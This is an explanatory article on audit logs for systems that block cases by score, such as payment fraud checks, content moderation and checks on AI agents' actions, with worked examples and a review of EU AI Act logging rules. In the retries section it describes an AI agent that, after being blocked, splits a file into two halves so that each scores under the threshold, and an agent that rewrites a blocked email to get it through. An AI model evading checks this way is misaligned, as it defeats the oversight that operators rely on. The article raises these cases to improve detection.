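# Audit logs of decision scores in AI systems that block automatically

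## Blocking by score and recording the decision

Many AI systems automatically decide whether to allow something, such as a card payment, a social network post, or an action by an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself). These systems commonly compute a decision score for each case and block the case if the score reaches a set threshold. The system then writes a decision record of what it did, and these records, kept in order, form the decision log. Months later, the log may be the only evidence available when a customer asks why her payment failed or the operator wants to know whether the system blocks too much.

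In payment fraud checks, the processor scores each incoming payment. Stripe's scores run from 0 to 99, and by default it blocks payments that score 75 or higher (*Transaction risk prevention*). In content moderation, a model trained to classify posts gives each one a confidence score, and a platform such as Meta automatically removes posts above a chosen score, according to a Meta Oversight Board case text in the legal database CYRILLA. For AI agents, *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that scores each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) before it runs and blocks it if the score is at or above a threshold.

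### From signals to a block

Usually the decision score combines several signals. Each signal yields a component score, and each component score has a weight, the factor by which it counts. With component scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃, the rule is:

decision score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃; block if the decision score ≥ threshold.

Liu and colleagues use this form with four components, based on what a command does, which files it touches, which known dangerous patterns it matches and how it is built. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Other systems simply add points. The web firewall described in OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* gives a request 5 points for each critical rule it matches and fewer for less severe rules, then denies the request if the total reaches the threshold.

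Take an invented company whose customers use an AI agent to send files. Before each transfer, a check computes three component scores between 0 and 1. The content score is higher the more the file looks like confidential data, the destination score is higher for riskier receiving addresses, and the account-history score is higher for customers with past violations. For one transfer the check finds:

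| Component | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Destination | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Account history | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| **Decision score** | | | **0.61** |

The threshold is 0.60, so the check blocks the transfer. Content and destination together contribute only 0.59, so the 0.02 from the customer's nearly spotless history puts the total over the threshold. The check would also have allowed the transfer if the content score had been 0.79 instead of 0.82.

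Nothing in the arithmetic supports reading 0.61 as a 61% chance of harm. Liu and colleagues call their own sum "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability". To find out whether scores match the observed frequency of harm, which is called calibration, somebody has to check them against outcomes. Scores can also drift when the model behind them changes. In its developer guide *Moderation*, OpenAI warns that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, and it tells developers to treat the scores as signals and "not as an automatic blocking decision".

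The threshold is a setting someone chooses for the system, not a property of the case being scored. In Cloudflare's *Evaluation example*, a web request scores 26 points. The firewall acts on the request when the threshold is 25, but would not if the threshold were 40.

Some blocks come from fixed rules rather than scores. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a risk score must not replace fixed prohibitions. For example, a policy may forbid sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, whatever the risk score. Liu and colleagues likewise deny a command outright when their software cannot parse it and it contains high-risk elements. In the file-transfer example, every block comes from the score, but a real log has to show whether a score or a fixed rule caused each block. Otherwise, someone may later try to explain a block with a score that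 played no part in it.

### One month of decisions

Over one month the company's check makes 100,000 decisions.

| Decision score | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 98,000 | Allowed |
| 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 1,000 | Allowed |
| 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 500 | Blocked |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 300 | Blocked |
| 0.8 or more | 200 | Blocked |

Real scores also cluster at the low end. Bambora's *risk thresholds*, a payment processor's settings guide, reports that 90% of orders score below 5 on a scale that runs to 100, and 2% score 30 or more. The default setting rejects orders that score above 60. Worldline publishes the same breakdown and says it is based on millions of evaluated transactions.

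The company's log shows 1,000 blocks, a flag rate of 1%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the system blocks or flags, rightly or wrongly, and anyone can read it from the log. The quantities people care about are harder to get. A transfer counts as harmful here if it would expose data that the customer had no right to send. A false block is a harmless transfer that the check blocked, and a missed harm is a harmful transfer that it allowed. The base rate is the share of all transfers that are harmful, whether or not the check blocked them.

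The log contains none of these. Here are two invented sets of facts, each of which would have produced exactly the month of scores above:

| | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transfers blocked | 900 | 200 |
| False blocks | 100 | 800 |
| Missed harms | 100 | 300 |
| Base rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| False-block rate (share of harmless transfers blocked) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Miss rate (share of harmful transfers allowed) | 10% | 60% |
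| Flag rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Under A the check works well. Under B it stops fewer than half of the harmful transfers, and four in five of its blocks hit people who did nothing wrong. B's false-block rate is only 0.8%, but most of its blocks are false because the base rate of harm is low, with about 200 harmless transfers for every harmful one. If the company learned from another source that only 100 of the month's transfers were harmful, it would know without reviewing any blocks that at least 900 of its 1,000 were false.

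People mistake flag rates for evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that reviews each action of the company's coding agent before it runs. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The 10% figure doesn't support that claim, because it would be the same if every denial had been a mistake. Anthropic tested accuracy separately, and those tests are the relevant evidence.

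The company can't simply look up which blocks were right, mostly because blocking an action prevents anyone from seeing what it would have led to. If the system blocks a file transfer, for example, nobody finds out whether the file would have leaked. This problem is called selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Complaints help a little. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards, which can limit access to a model once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, may occasionally flag legitimate security research. It tells customers who think it has wrongly limited their access to contact support. But appeals come from people who notice the block and think it is worth their time to argue, so they aren't a representative sample.

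The log can be used to calculate exactly how moving the threshold changes the flag rate. The company would have blocked 500 transfers at 0.70 and 2,000 at 0.50. The log does not show how many more transfers would be wrongly blocked for each one no longer wrongly allowed, but operators make that trade-off anyway. After 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence that its classifier for graphic and violent content needed before removing posts originating in Israel and Gaza. According to the case text in CYRILLA, this removed more posts but lowered the chance of leaving violating posts up. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a move in the other direction, with filters that would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). If a log did not record the threshold in force, such changes would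 make it look as though posts had got worse and then better.

### Debugging logs and audit trails

The logs that nearly all software already keeps are not adequate audit records, because programmers write them for their own use. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) describes ordinary log entries as loosely structured notes for a developer to read during an incident, written wherever the programmer thought to add them, with no guarantee that the set is complete. Tallam describes audit records as evidence for an outsider. They have the same fields every time, there is one for every decision, and later alterations are detectable. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* adds rules about who may read the record and how long it must be kept.

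An audit trail combines a decision log with records of changes and approvals so that an outsider can reconstruct and check decisions. For the blocked transfer, a debugging entry might read "blocked, score 0.61". That is enough for the engineer who set the weights last week and can look up the threshold. An auditor a year later needs the component scores, the weights and threshold used that day, and a record of who chose the threshold of 0.60.

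The threshold in force at the time of a decision is easy to lose. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes an optional control that blocks more payments while an account is under fraud pressure and relaxes when the threat passes, so identical payments made a day apart could get different decisions. Stripe's published sample record for a blocked payment includes a score of 92, a reason code and a message that Stripe blocked the charge as too risky, but no threshold. A merchant can act on this record but can't check the decision from it alone.

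Shortcuts that save processing can also leave gaps in the log. OWASP CRS has an option to stop inspecting a request as soon as its headers alone bring the score to the threshold. The firewall then never examines the body of the request, and the developers warn that the log may be incomplete. Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example* shows a milder problem. The main log entry for a stopped request lists only the final rule, "Inbound Anomaly Score Exceeded", and a reader must open another set of logs to learn which rules added to the score.

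*Brain API* (2026) poses six questions that an auditor might ask about a decision by software that controls AI agents, and counts how many a reader could answer from the record alone. A reader could answer two from an ordinary log of admissions and rejections, and all six from the paper's own fuller record. These counts deserve some discount because the same people wrote the questions and the system, and the test of whether a decision could be re-derived covered only ten decisions. Three of the six questions also concern alternatives that the software weighed, and a plain allow-or-block check doesn't weigh any. The question that applies best to scoring systems is whether someone can derive the decision again from the record, which isn't possible if the record is only "blocked, score 0.61".

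In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this, and auditing is the work of examining that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, which seems right, but a system can be auditable without being accountable. The file-transfer company could keep flawless records of all 100,000 decisions and still answer to nobody if no one outside the company had the right to see them.

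### Three uses that pull apart

People want a decision log for three jobs. One is reconstructing a decision, or working out what inputs the check received and how it reached 0.61. This requires a detailed record of the individual case. Even a detailed record has limits. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* points out that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. The arithmetic explains the score of 0.61 but not why the content model gave that file 0.82.

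The log is also used to measure and adjust the system, so it must cover every transfer. The 99,000 allowed transfers matter as much as the 1,000 blocked ones for this purpose, because every harmful transfer the system missed is among them. Each field must mean the same thing in every record, and the log needs a way to attach outcomes that turn up weeks later.

The log's remaining use is to help the company answer for a decision to a customer, a regulator or a court, which requires facts that no score contains. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes an agent whose history shows that it sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or who could retract the message. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the relevant records, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. For example, if the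 company requires a second person to approve any change of threshold but the log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether anyone followed the rule.

A log built for one purpose can easily fail at another. If the company keeps full detail on blocked transfers and discards the rest, it can reconstruct any block but can't measure its miss rate. A random sample of all decisions would let it estimate a good deal about the system, but may not include the decision a particular customer complains about. Records kept to answer for decisions can also be distorted, because the people who write them know what they are for. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on how such record-keeping changes organisations. Most respondents who reported a change called it positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, choosing favourable categories or falsifying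 entries. If reviewers at the file-transfer company shade their notes on overturned blocks to avoid blame, the company's estimate of how often its check is wrong will be based on those distorted notes.

Keeping everything is not a solution either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs expose private records and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. A complete log of the company's transfers would contain a copy of every confidential file the check was supposed to protect.

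## Choosing what each record contains

The file-transfer company can't keep everything, so it has to choose in advance which facts about each decision to record. Nian and colleagues note that if a fact is missing from every record and leaves no other trace, no later analysis can recover it.

### One record, field by field

A full record of the blocked transfer might look like this, with invented identifiers and version numbers.

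| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:32:07 UTC | When did the check decide? |
| Case identifier | Transfer T-7731 | Which transfer is this, and which other records concern it? |
| Requester | File agent, for customer C-204, task K-88 | Who wanted the transfer, and for what task? |
| Input | Hash of the file, pointer to a stored copy, receiving address, account history at that moment | What did the check examine? |
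| Component scores | Content 0.82, destination 0.60, account history 0.10 | Which signals raised the score? |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | How much did each signal count? |
| Decision score | 0.61 | What total did the check compare with the threshold? |
| Threshold | 0.60 | What total was enough for a block? |
| Versions | Content model 4.2, destination model 2.0, rules 17 | Which software would reproduce the decision? |
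| Outcome | Blocked; file not sent | What did the check decide, and did the decision take effect? |
| Reason | Score reached threshold; no fixed rule applied | Did the score or a fixed rule cause the block? |
| Release probability | 0 | What chance did the transfer have of going through despite its score? |
| Human review | None when written | Did a person confirm or override the decision? |
| Correction | None when written | Did anyone later find a mistake? |

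The hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. The case identifier links everything else in the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends tying every view of an action to the same identifier, so that a later explanation can't become separated from the event it explains.

The requester field needs to identify the person responsible for the agent's actions as well as the agent itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Even when an agent has a valid login, there may be no way to tell whose task it was carrying out.

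Some inputs change after the decision. The account-history score of 0.10 depends on the violations on file that morning, so if the record holds only the account number, re-running the check next year would give a different score. Tallam's proposed record has a similar gap. It contains the chain of people and agents behind an action, the decision, the policy clauses that produced it, links to related records and a cryptographic seal. Tallam says that re-running a recorded action under the recorded clauses reproduces the decision. But his decision procedure also uses the state of the session, such as whether the agent has already read something confidential. The record doesn't include that state, so an auditor would have to rebuild it from the linked records.

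Tallam's record does include a field that many designs lack, a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried out the decision. The outcome row above has two parts because a file that the check decides to block can still leave if a later step fails.

A release probability of 0 shows that a transfer had no chance of being let through, which a blank does not. If the company later lets 2% of would-be blocks through at random to see what happens, analysts will need the exact release probability for every transfer, including those that stayed blocked, to estimate how often the check is wrong.

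The last two rows describe the situation when the record was written. Under Tallam's design, nobody edits a finished record, and a correction is a new record that points back to the old one. If a reviewer overturns the block on 16 May, the company writes a second record with the reviewer's identity, the time and the grounds. Changing "blocked" to "allowed" in the original would remove the evidence that the customer waited two days.

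Published lists of fields differ, and the European draft standard on AI logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the EU AI Act, treats six fields as mandatory: system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. A record reading "file check, 14 May, T-7731, blocked, C-204, high risk" fills all six fields and may look complete, but a reader could not tell from it why the check blocked the transfer.

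### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues derive their requirements from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. The auditor must state what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with a given policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. They derive one dimension of auditability from each part of the verdict.

*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can reconstruct what the system did. Nian and colleagues measure it by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields preserved for each one. A log that contains only "blocked, score 0.61" for every transfer would do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second.

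*Lifecycle coverage* extends this to the phases around an action, such as retries, approvals and hand-overs. It too uses two measures, because a log that covers nine of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

*Policy checkability* means that an auditor can determine mechanically, from the record, whether the system followed a rule. *Responsibility attribution* means that the record traces an action from the component that carried it out back to whoever set the task. If the customer's agent hands the transfer to a second agent and only the second appears in the log, the transfer can't be traced back any further. This problem is common when several agents work together because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes, no single log then captures the whole decision. *Evidence integrity* means that the record is protected against undetected changes,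 and the other four dimensions depend on it.

The framework is useful as a checklist but less developed as a standard that a system could pass or fail. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it reaches a chosen minimum on every dimension, but they don't explain where to set the minimums, and they haven't fully audited a deployed system. They argue only informally that five dimensions are enough, as they acknowledge.

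### What a missing field makes uncheckable

Policy checkability bears most directly on which fields to record. Nian and colleagues restrict it to rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Call such a rule π, and let F be the set of fields needed to decide it. Checking π against the log can show that the system complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. They formalize the result about missing fields in Proposition 1, which holds that π is undecidable from the log if some field in F appears in none of the records that could bear on π.

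The proof is short. Deciding π requires every field in F to appear somewhere among the relevant records, and one of them appears nowhere.

Nian and colleagues say that this isn't a deep result. It is also slightly too strong for rules with several conditions. Suppose a transfer must be under 10 MB and have a manager's approval. If the record has no approval field, an auditor can still tell that a 50 MB transfer broke the rule, but can't confirm that one under 10 MB complied.

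Here is what happens when the company drops one field at a time from its records, using rules it might plausibly have.

| Field removed | Rule that nobody can now check |
|---|---|
| Time | The company answers appeals within ten days of the block |
| Requester | The agent sends files only for customers who authorised it |
| Threshold | The check blocks every transfer that reaches the threshold and no others, unless a fixed rule applies |
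| Versions | Only models that passed the company's tests may score transfers |
| Reason | Every block based on a fixed rule goes to a second reviewer |
| Release probability | The company never releases transfers at random if they score above 0.8 |
| Human review | Only trained staff may override a block |

Losing the weights does less damage because, unlike a reviewer's name, they can be calculated from several records. This one record is not enough, since weights of about 0.39, 0.46 and 0.15 would also produce 0.61. But three sufficiently different transfers that the check scored under the same weights are enough to solve for all three.

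Nian and colleagues tested one way to recover missing names. They embedded statistical signals in the text that agents produced, so that an auditor could later work out which agent had written what. With all agent identifiers removed, the method correctly attributed about 22% to 24% of the output, compared with 4% at best for the alternatives they tested. This is progress, but it's a poor substitute for a requester field.

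*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 person-hours setting up a tool to trace its language-model workflows. The tool recorded usage by client organisation and not by individual, so the log couldn't identify the person who had verified a result. EU law requires that identification for certain high-risk systems. To add this information, the company would have had to change its login system as well as its logging, and tracking individuals might have created a privacy problem.

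Adding fields to a record doesn't help with every question. A machine can check whether a reviewer approved a file transfer, but that check doesn't cover whether the file was confidential, which depends on what its contents mean and who had rights to it.

### How much to keep

**Blocked cases or all cases.** If the company recorded only blocked transfers, it would write 1,000 records a month instead of 100,000 and hold no data on customers whose files went through. Most disputes start with a block, so these records would cover them. But if an allowed file turned out to have leaked, the company couldn't tell the people whose data it contained how the check had scored it. It also couldn't tell which 1,000 additional transfers a threshold of 0.50 would have stopped.

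A compromise is to vary the detail with the risk. Surapani and colleagues mention capturing the full history of high-risk actions and summaries of low-risk ones. The company could keep the scores for every transfer but store files only for those that scored high. However, the score would then determine how much evidence survives. If the content model mistakenly gave a harmful file 0.05, the company would have the score but no file to learn from. It should also keep the files for a small random sample of low-scoring transfers.

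**Total or components.** Recording only the total score reveals less about the customer and, if the log leaks, less about how to evade the check. But different transfers can have the same total. A transfer with a content score of 0.40, a destination score of 0.90 and an account-history score of 0.70 also totals 0.61. If the company changed the weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the original transfer would score 0.68 and stay blocked, while this one would score 0.58 and go through. The company couldn't predict that difference from the totals alone. Recording the components adds only three small numbers, and restricting who can read them is a better way to handle the risk of leaks than omitting them.

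The hardest choice is whether to keep the full input, a redacted version or a hash, because the case against keeping the full input is strong. An engineer who has the full input can rerun the content model and look for what raised the score to 0.82, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log becomes a high-value target.

Redaction reduces the harm from a leak, but it can also remove the evidence. If the content score was high because of a column of bank account numbers, a copy without them will probably score much lower, and the block will look like a mistake. A hash exposes far less, and anyone who still has the original can use it to prove that the check examined that file. However, a hash doesn't show what the file contained, and it stops matching if a single character changes. It also protects short, guessable inputs such as email addresses poorly, since an attacker can hash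 likely addresses until one matches.

*Traccia* (2026), a platform that generates compliance records from software monitoring data, combines the two by storing hashes of the input and output and redacting sensitive content before the record leaves the system. An auditor with only the redacted text can't check it against the hash of the original, so someone has to keep the original. The file-transfer company could rely on the customer, who normally keeps the file, but not when the customer has something to hide. The company would do better to put the hash in the record and keep the file in a separate store that fewer people can read, with an earlier deletion date.

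**Every event or a sample.** A random 1% sample of the month's decisions would contain about 1,000 records, enough to estimate the flag rate as 1%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. It would include only about 10 of the 1,000 blocks, so if a blocked customer complained, there would be a 99% chance that the company had no record of the decision. *ComplianceAtlas* classes logging only a sample as a compliance gap. This is its own interpretation of the law, but logging only a sample does seem inadequate in practice for a system that blocks people.

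Avoiding delay is a weak reason to record only a sample of decisions. Nian and colleagues tested a tool that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs and writes a signed record of it. Checking and recording together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. They built the tool themselves and nobody else has replicated the measurement, but the conclusion would hold unless the measurement was wrong by a very large factor. The main problems with recording everything are storage and privacy, and both come mostly from the inputs, so the company can record every decision and keep only a sample of the input files.

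### Rounding, versions and retries

The record should hold the numbers that the software actually compared, rounded only when someone displays them. If the company stores its component scores to one decimal place, the blocked transfer's scores become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the total becomes 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.60, exactly on the threshold. The rule still blocks at 0.60, but the outcome now depends on details such as how the software represents decimal fractions. The same three rounded scores also fit any true total from 0.55 to just under 0.65, and the check would have allowed transfers below 0.60. Rounding the total is confusing too, because a transfer that scored 0.598 appears in the log as "0.60, allowed".

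Replaying a decision means recomputing it from its recorded inputs and versions, which is impossible without a version number. Suppose the company upgrades its content model in June and the new version gives the same file 0.74. The total falls to 0.57, and anyone repeating the calculation in July will conclude that the check should have allowed the transfer. If the record included the version, they could use model 4.2 instead, provided someone had kept a copy. There may be no copy if an outside supplier runs the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions on the EU AI Act, therefore asks whether logs record each call to an external AI component, what it returned and which version it was. If the supplier has retired the old version, the recorded component score may be the only remaining evidence of how that version affected the decision.

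Missing retries are harder to notice, because every record in the log can be accurate. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, or that the agent then changed the content and got a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the policy.

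The same could happen to the company. After the block at 0.61, the agent splits the file in two and tries again. Each half gets a content score of 0.70, so each transfer scores 0.55 and goes through. The log now holds one block and two ordinary transfers with different hashes, connected only by the shared task identifier, K-88. Sampling events individually would almost certainly lose this connection, since a 1% sample has a one in ten thousand chance of keeping both the block and a given retry.

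The company should write "no earlier attempt" where that is true, because a blank field could also mean that nobody recorded an earlier attempt. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure of lifecycle coverage, which can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

### When a person takes over

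Almost every field so far records what the software does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of high-risk work done jointly by people and AI systems need more, because many serious failures come from breakdowns between the two. For example, someone may be unsure who is in charge, or may nominally supervise a system without controlling it. The paper proposes a minimum schema of six items: authority transitions, the system's declared and observed role, oversight checkpoints, repair episodes, grounding signals and ownership of the final decision. The terms "grounding" and "repair" come from the study of conversation, where they mean establishing a shared understanding and fixing a misunderstanding.

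Surapani and colleagues also propose a list of fields, for agents' calls to tools such as databases and email. The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

| What an auditor wants to know | Interaction-trace schema | Tool-call fields |
|---|---|---|
| Who held authority, and when did it pass to someone else? | Authority transitions | Delegation chain at the time of the call; scope and validity of the authorisation |
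| What was the system there to do? | Declared and observed role | Task or instruction behind the call |
| Did a person check? | Oversight checkpoints | Approval status |
| Did person and system understand each other? | Grounding signals, repair episodes | No field |
| Who owned the final decision? | Final decision ownership | No separate field |
| What went in and came out? | No field | Redacted inputs, outputs |
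| Why did the check allow or block? | No field | Policy outcome, risk score, matched rule |
| What led to the call? | No field | Provenance links, which Surapani and colleagues rank among the costliest to record |

No person was involved in the 0.61 block on 14 May, so the tool-call fields matter most and most of the interaction-trace schema would be empty. The interaction-trace fields matter more on 16 May, when a reviewer overturns the block. According to the OWASP AI Security Verification Standard, as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), logs of certain security-critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. Those four facts show that a particular reviewer released the file, but not whether the reviewer saw the file, its score and the address it was going to, or only a button marked "release".

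*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, illustrates this point with a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. The question is whether the organisation could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which score and model version were involved, and whether the clinician was able to intervene at the time of the decision. The post gives no data for its claim that few organisations could. Still, each of these items can become a field in an override record, and most of the answers are already in the company's systems when the reviewer opens the case.

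The fuller schema is harder to justify on present evidence. Its proponents illustrate it with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. These examples can show why someone might want the fields, but not whether different people would fill them in consistently. A repair episode is harder to record consistently than the time and name on an approval, because somebody has to decide what counts as one. The most promising addition is the comparison of the check's declared role with its observed role, because the company could compute it from ordinary review records. For example, if the company's policy describes the check as advice to human reviewers, but the reviewers confirm every block within seconds, the check is in practice making the decisions.

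Some human behaviour produces no event to record. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who never uses an AI assistant, which looks like a failure of adoption in the assistant's logs, whatever the reason. The paper proposes storing each exchange as one object containing the situation that prompted the request, the response and the user's assessment of it. This format still can't capture behaviour that involves no exchange. A customer who gives up after a block and sends the file by post leaves the same later records as a customer who had nothing more to send.

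## Legal duties to log, retention and privacy

The file-transfer company chose its log fields to suit its own needs. Organisations whose systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk will have less choice, because the Act obliges them to log. Data protection law mostly restricts logging, and it applies to nearly everyone who records decisions about people, whether or not the AI Act requires the log.

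### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be built so that it can "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

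Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a check runs on the provider's servers and the deployer receives only the word "blocked", the deployer may have almost nothing to keep. A deployer who expects complaints should make sure the contract gives it access to the provider's fuller log.

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that year postponed them. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the law, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on machinery and medical devices.

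Article 12 requires logs to capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. It has no score field and doesn't mention thresholds or weights. The six fields that *ComplianceAtlas* treats as mandatory aren't in the article either.

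A rule based on purposes makes sense for a law that covers both exam software and medical devices, but it leaves open whether a log entry such as "14 May, T-7731, blocked" would be enough. The best argument for recording scores is the provider's duty to monitor. If an upgrade lowered the content score for the same file from 0.82 to 0.74, a log of outcomes alone would show at most that blocks had become rarer, not why. But a duty to record scores is inferred from the purpose of monitoring, and a provider that logged only outcomes and error messages could argue that it had complied. No case law yet contradicts that argument.

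The article gives an actual list only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to the European Commission, these logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

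Even this list has no similarity score or threshold, so a log that met the minimum wouldn't show how close a match was. It also covers only inputs that produced a match, so nobody could use it to estimate how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. There is a good reason to log only matches, though, since keeping every face would create a record of everyone who passed the camera.

### Blocking systems outside the high-risk class

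Most of the systems described so far aren't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include filtering job applications, deciding on access to education, evaluating creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it doesn't cover a payment processor's fraud score. Content moderation, ordinary web firewalls and checks on the actions of AI agents aren't on the list.

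The Act exempts systems whose use is on the list if they pose no significant risk, such as software that performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption is unlikely to cover a system that rejects people automatically, and it never covers one that profiles them.

The file-transfer check is therefore outside the high-risk class, but that depends on what the company sells it for. Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers, so the account-history score could become high-risk if the company marketed it to employers as a way to find careless staff. For now, the company has no duty under Articles 12, 19 or 26(6) to keep a log, and the six-month minimum doesn't apply.

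### Two unfinished standards

Providers that must comply will look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 lacks. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification for logging, and EN 18229-1 adapts that specification to the AI Act.

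EN 18229-1 is still a draft. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, according to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry of the same name (2026) lists 27 July as the end of the comment stage, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* gives the deadline as 20 August.

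The status of ISO/IEC 24970 is less clear. Smith reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German project page, uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the format used for published standards, but lists the European version as a final draft. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* also lists the international text as a final draft. A company would be safer not relying on a published edition until it has a copy.

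The EN draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A person whose transfer was blocked needs other information, because the approved version could block a harmless file even when used within its intended purpose.

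The CEN draft counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, which would cover a review that should have happened and didn't. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a leaked file, that could take years, compared with the Act's six months.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European listing of the ISO/IEC draft, sets out what logs can contain, including inputs, outputs, manual overrides and decisions such as approving a transaction. Most of this is optional, but providers must choose which events to log according to risk. The draft also gives the example of logging that starts only when something violates a threshold. A provider that logged the file-transfer check this way would record only the blocks and couldn't measure missed harms. It would have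 to justify its criteria for selecting events in the technical documentation.

The documentation must also specify how the system handles logging failures, such as a full log. For the file-transfer check, the company would have to decide whether a full log stops all transfers or lets them through unrecorded. Stopping them would better protect the evidence, but a storage fault would then cause thousands of false blocks.

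VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the rest of the ISO/IEC draft. Error records should include retry attempts and escalation, and user identifiers only where privacy permits. Long-term storage is only for logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes. This is hard to reconcile with the EN draft's rule on irreversible harm, unless the company counts finding the cause of a leak as a legal or regulatory purpose.

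### California names the data

California's Civil Rights Council regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep "automated-decision system data" along with other employment records. The term covers data used in or produced by applying an automated-decision system, as well as data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. Employers must keep these records for four years after the record is made or the personnel decision is taken, whichever is later.

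A score that helped to reject a job applicant is data resulting from such a system, so an employer in California couldn't delete it after six months on the ground that the law covers only events. However, the rule requires employers to preserve existing records, not software to produce them. If a recruitment tool reports only "reject" and never reveals its component scores, the employer may have none to preserve. Article 12, by contrast, requires the capacity to record but doesn't mention the score.

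Four years is a long time to keep inputs. Under a similar rule, the file-transfer company would eventually hold 4.8 million decision records, along with 48,000 blocked files if it stored every one.

### The case for keeping less

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data an audit log may hold and for how long. The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires (data minimisation), and may be kept in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so an organisation has to choose one for each purpose and be able to defend it.

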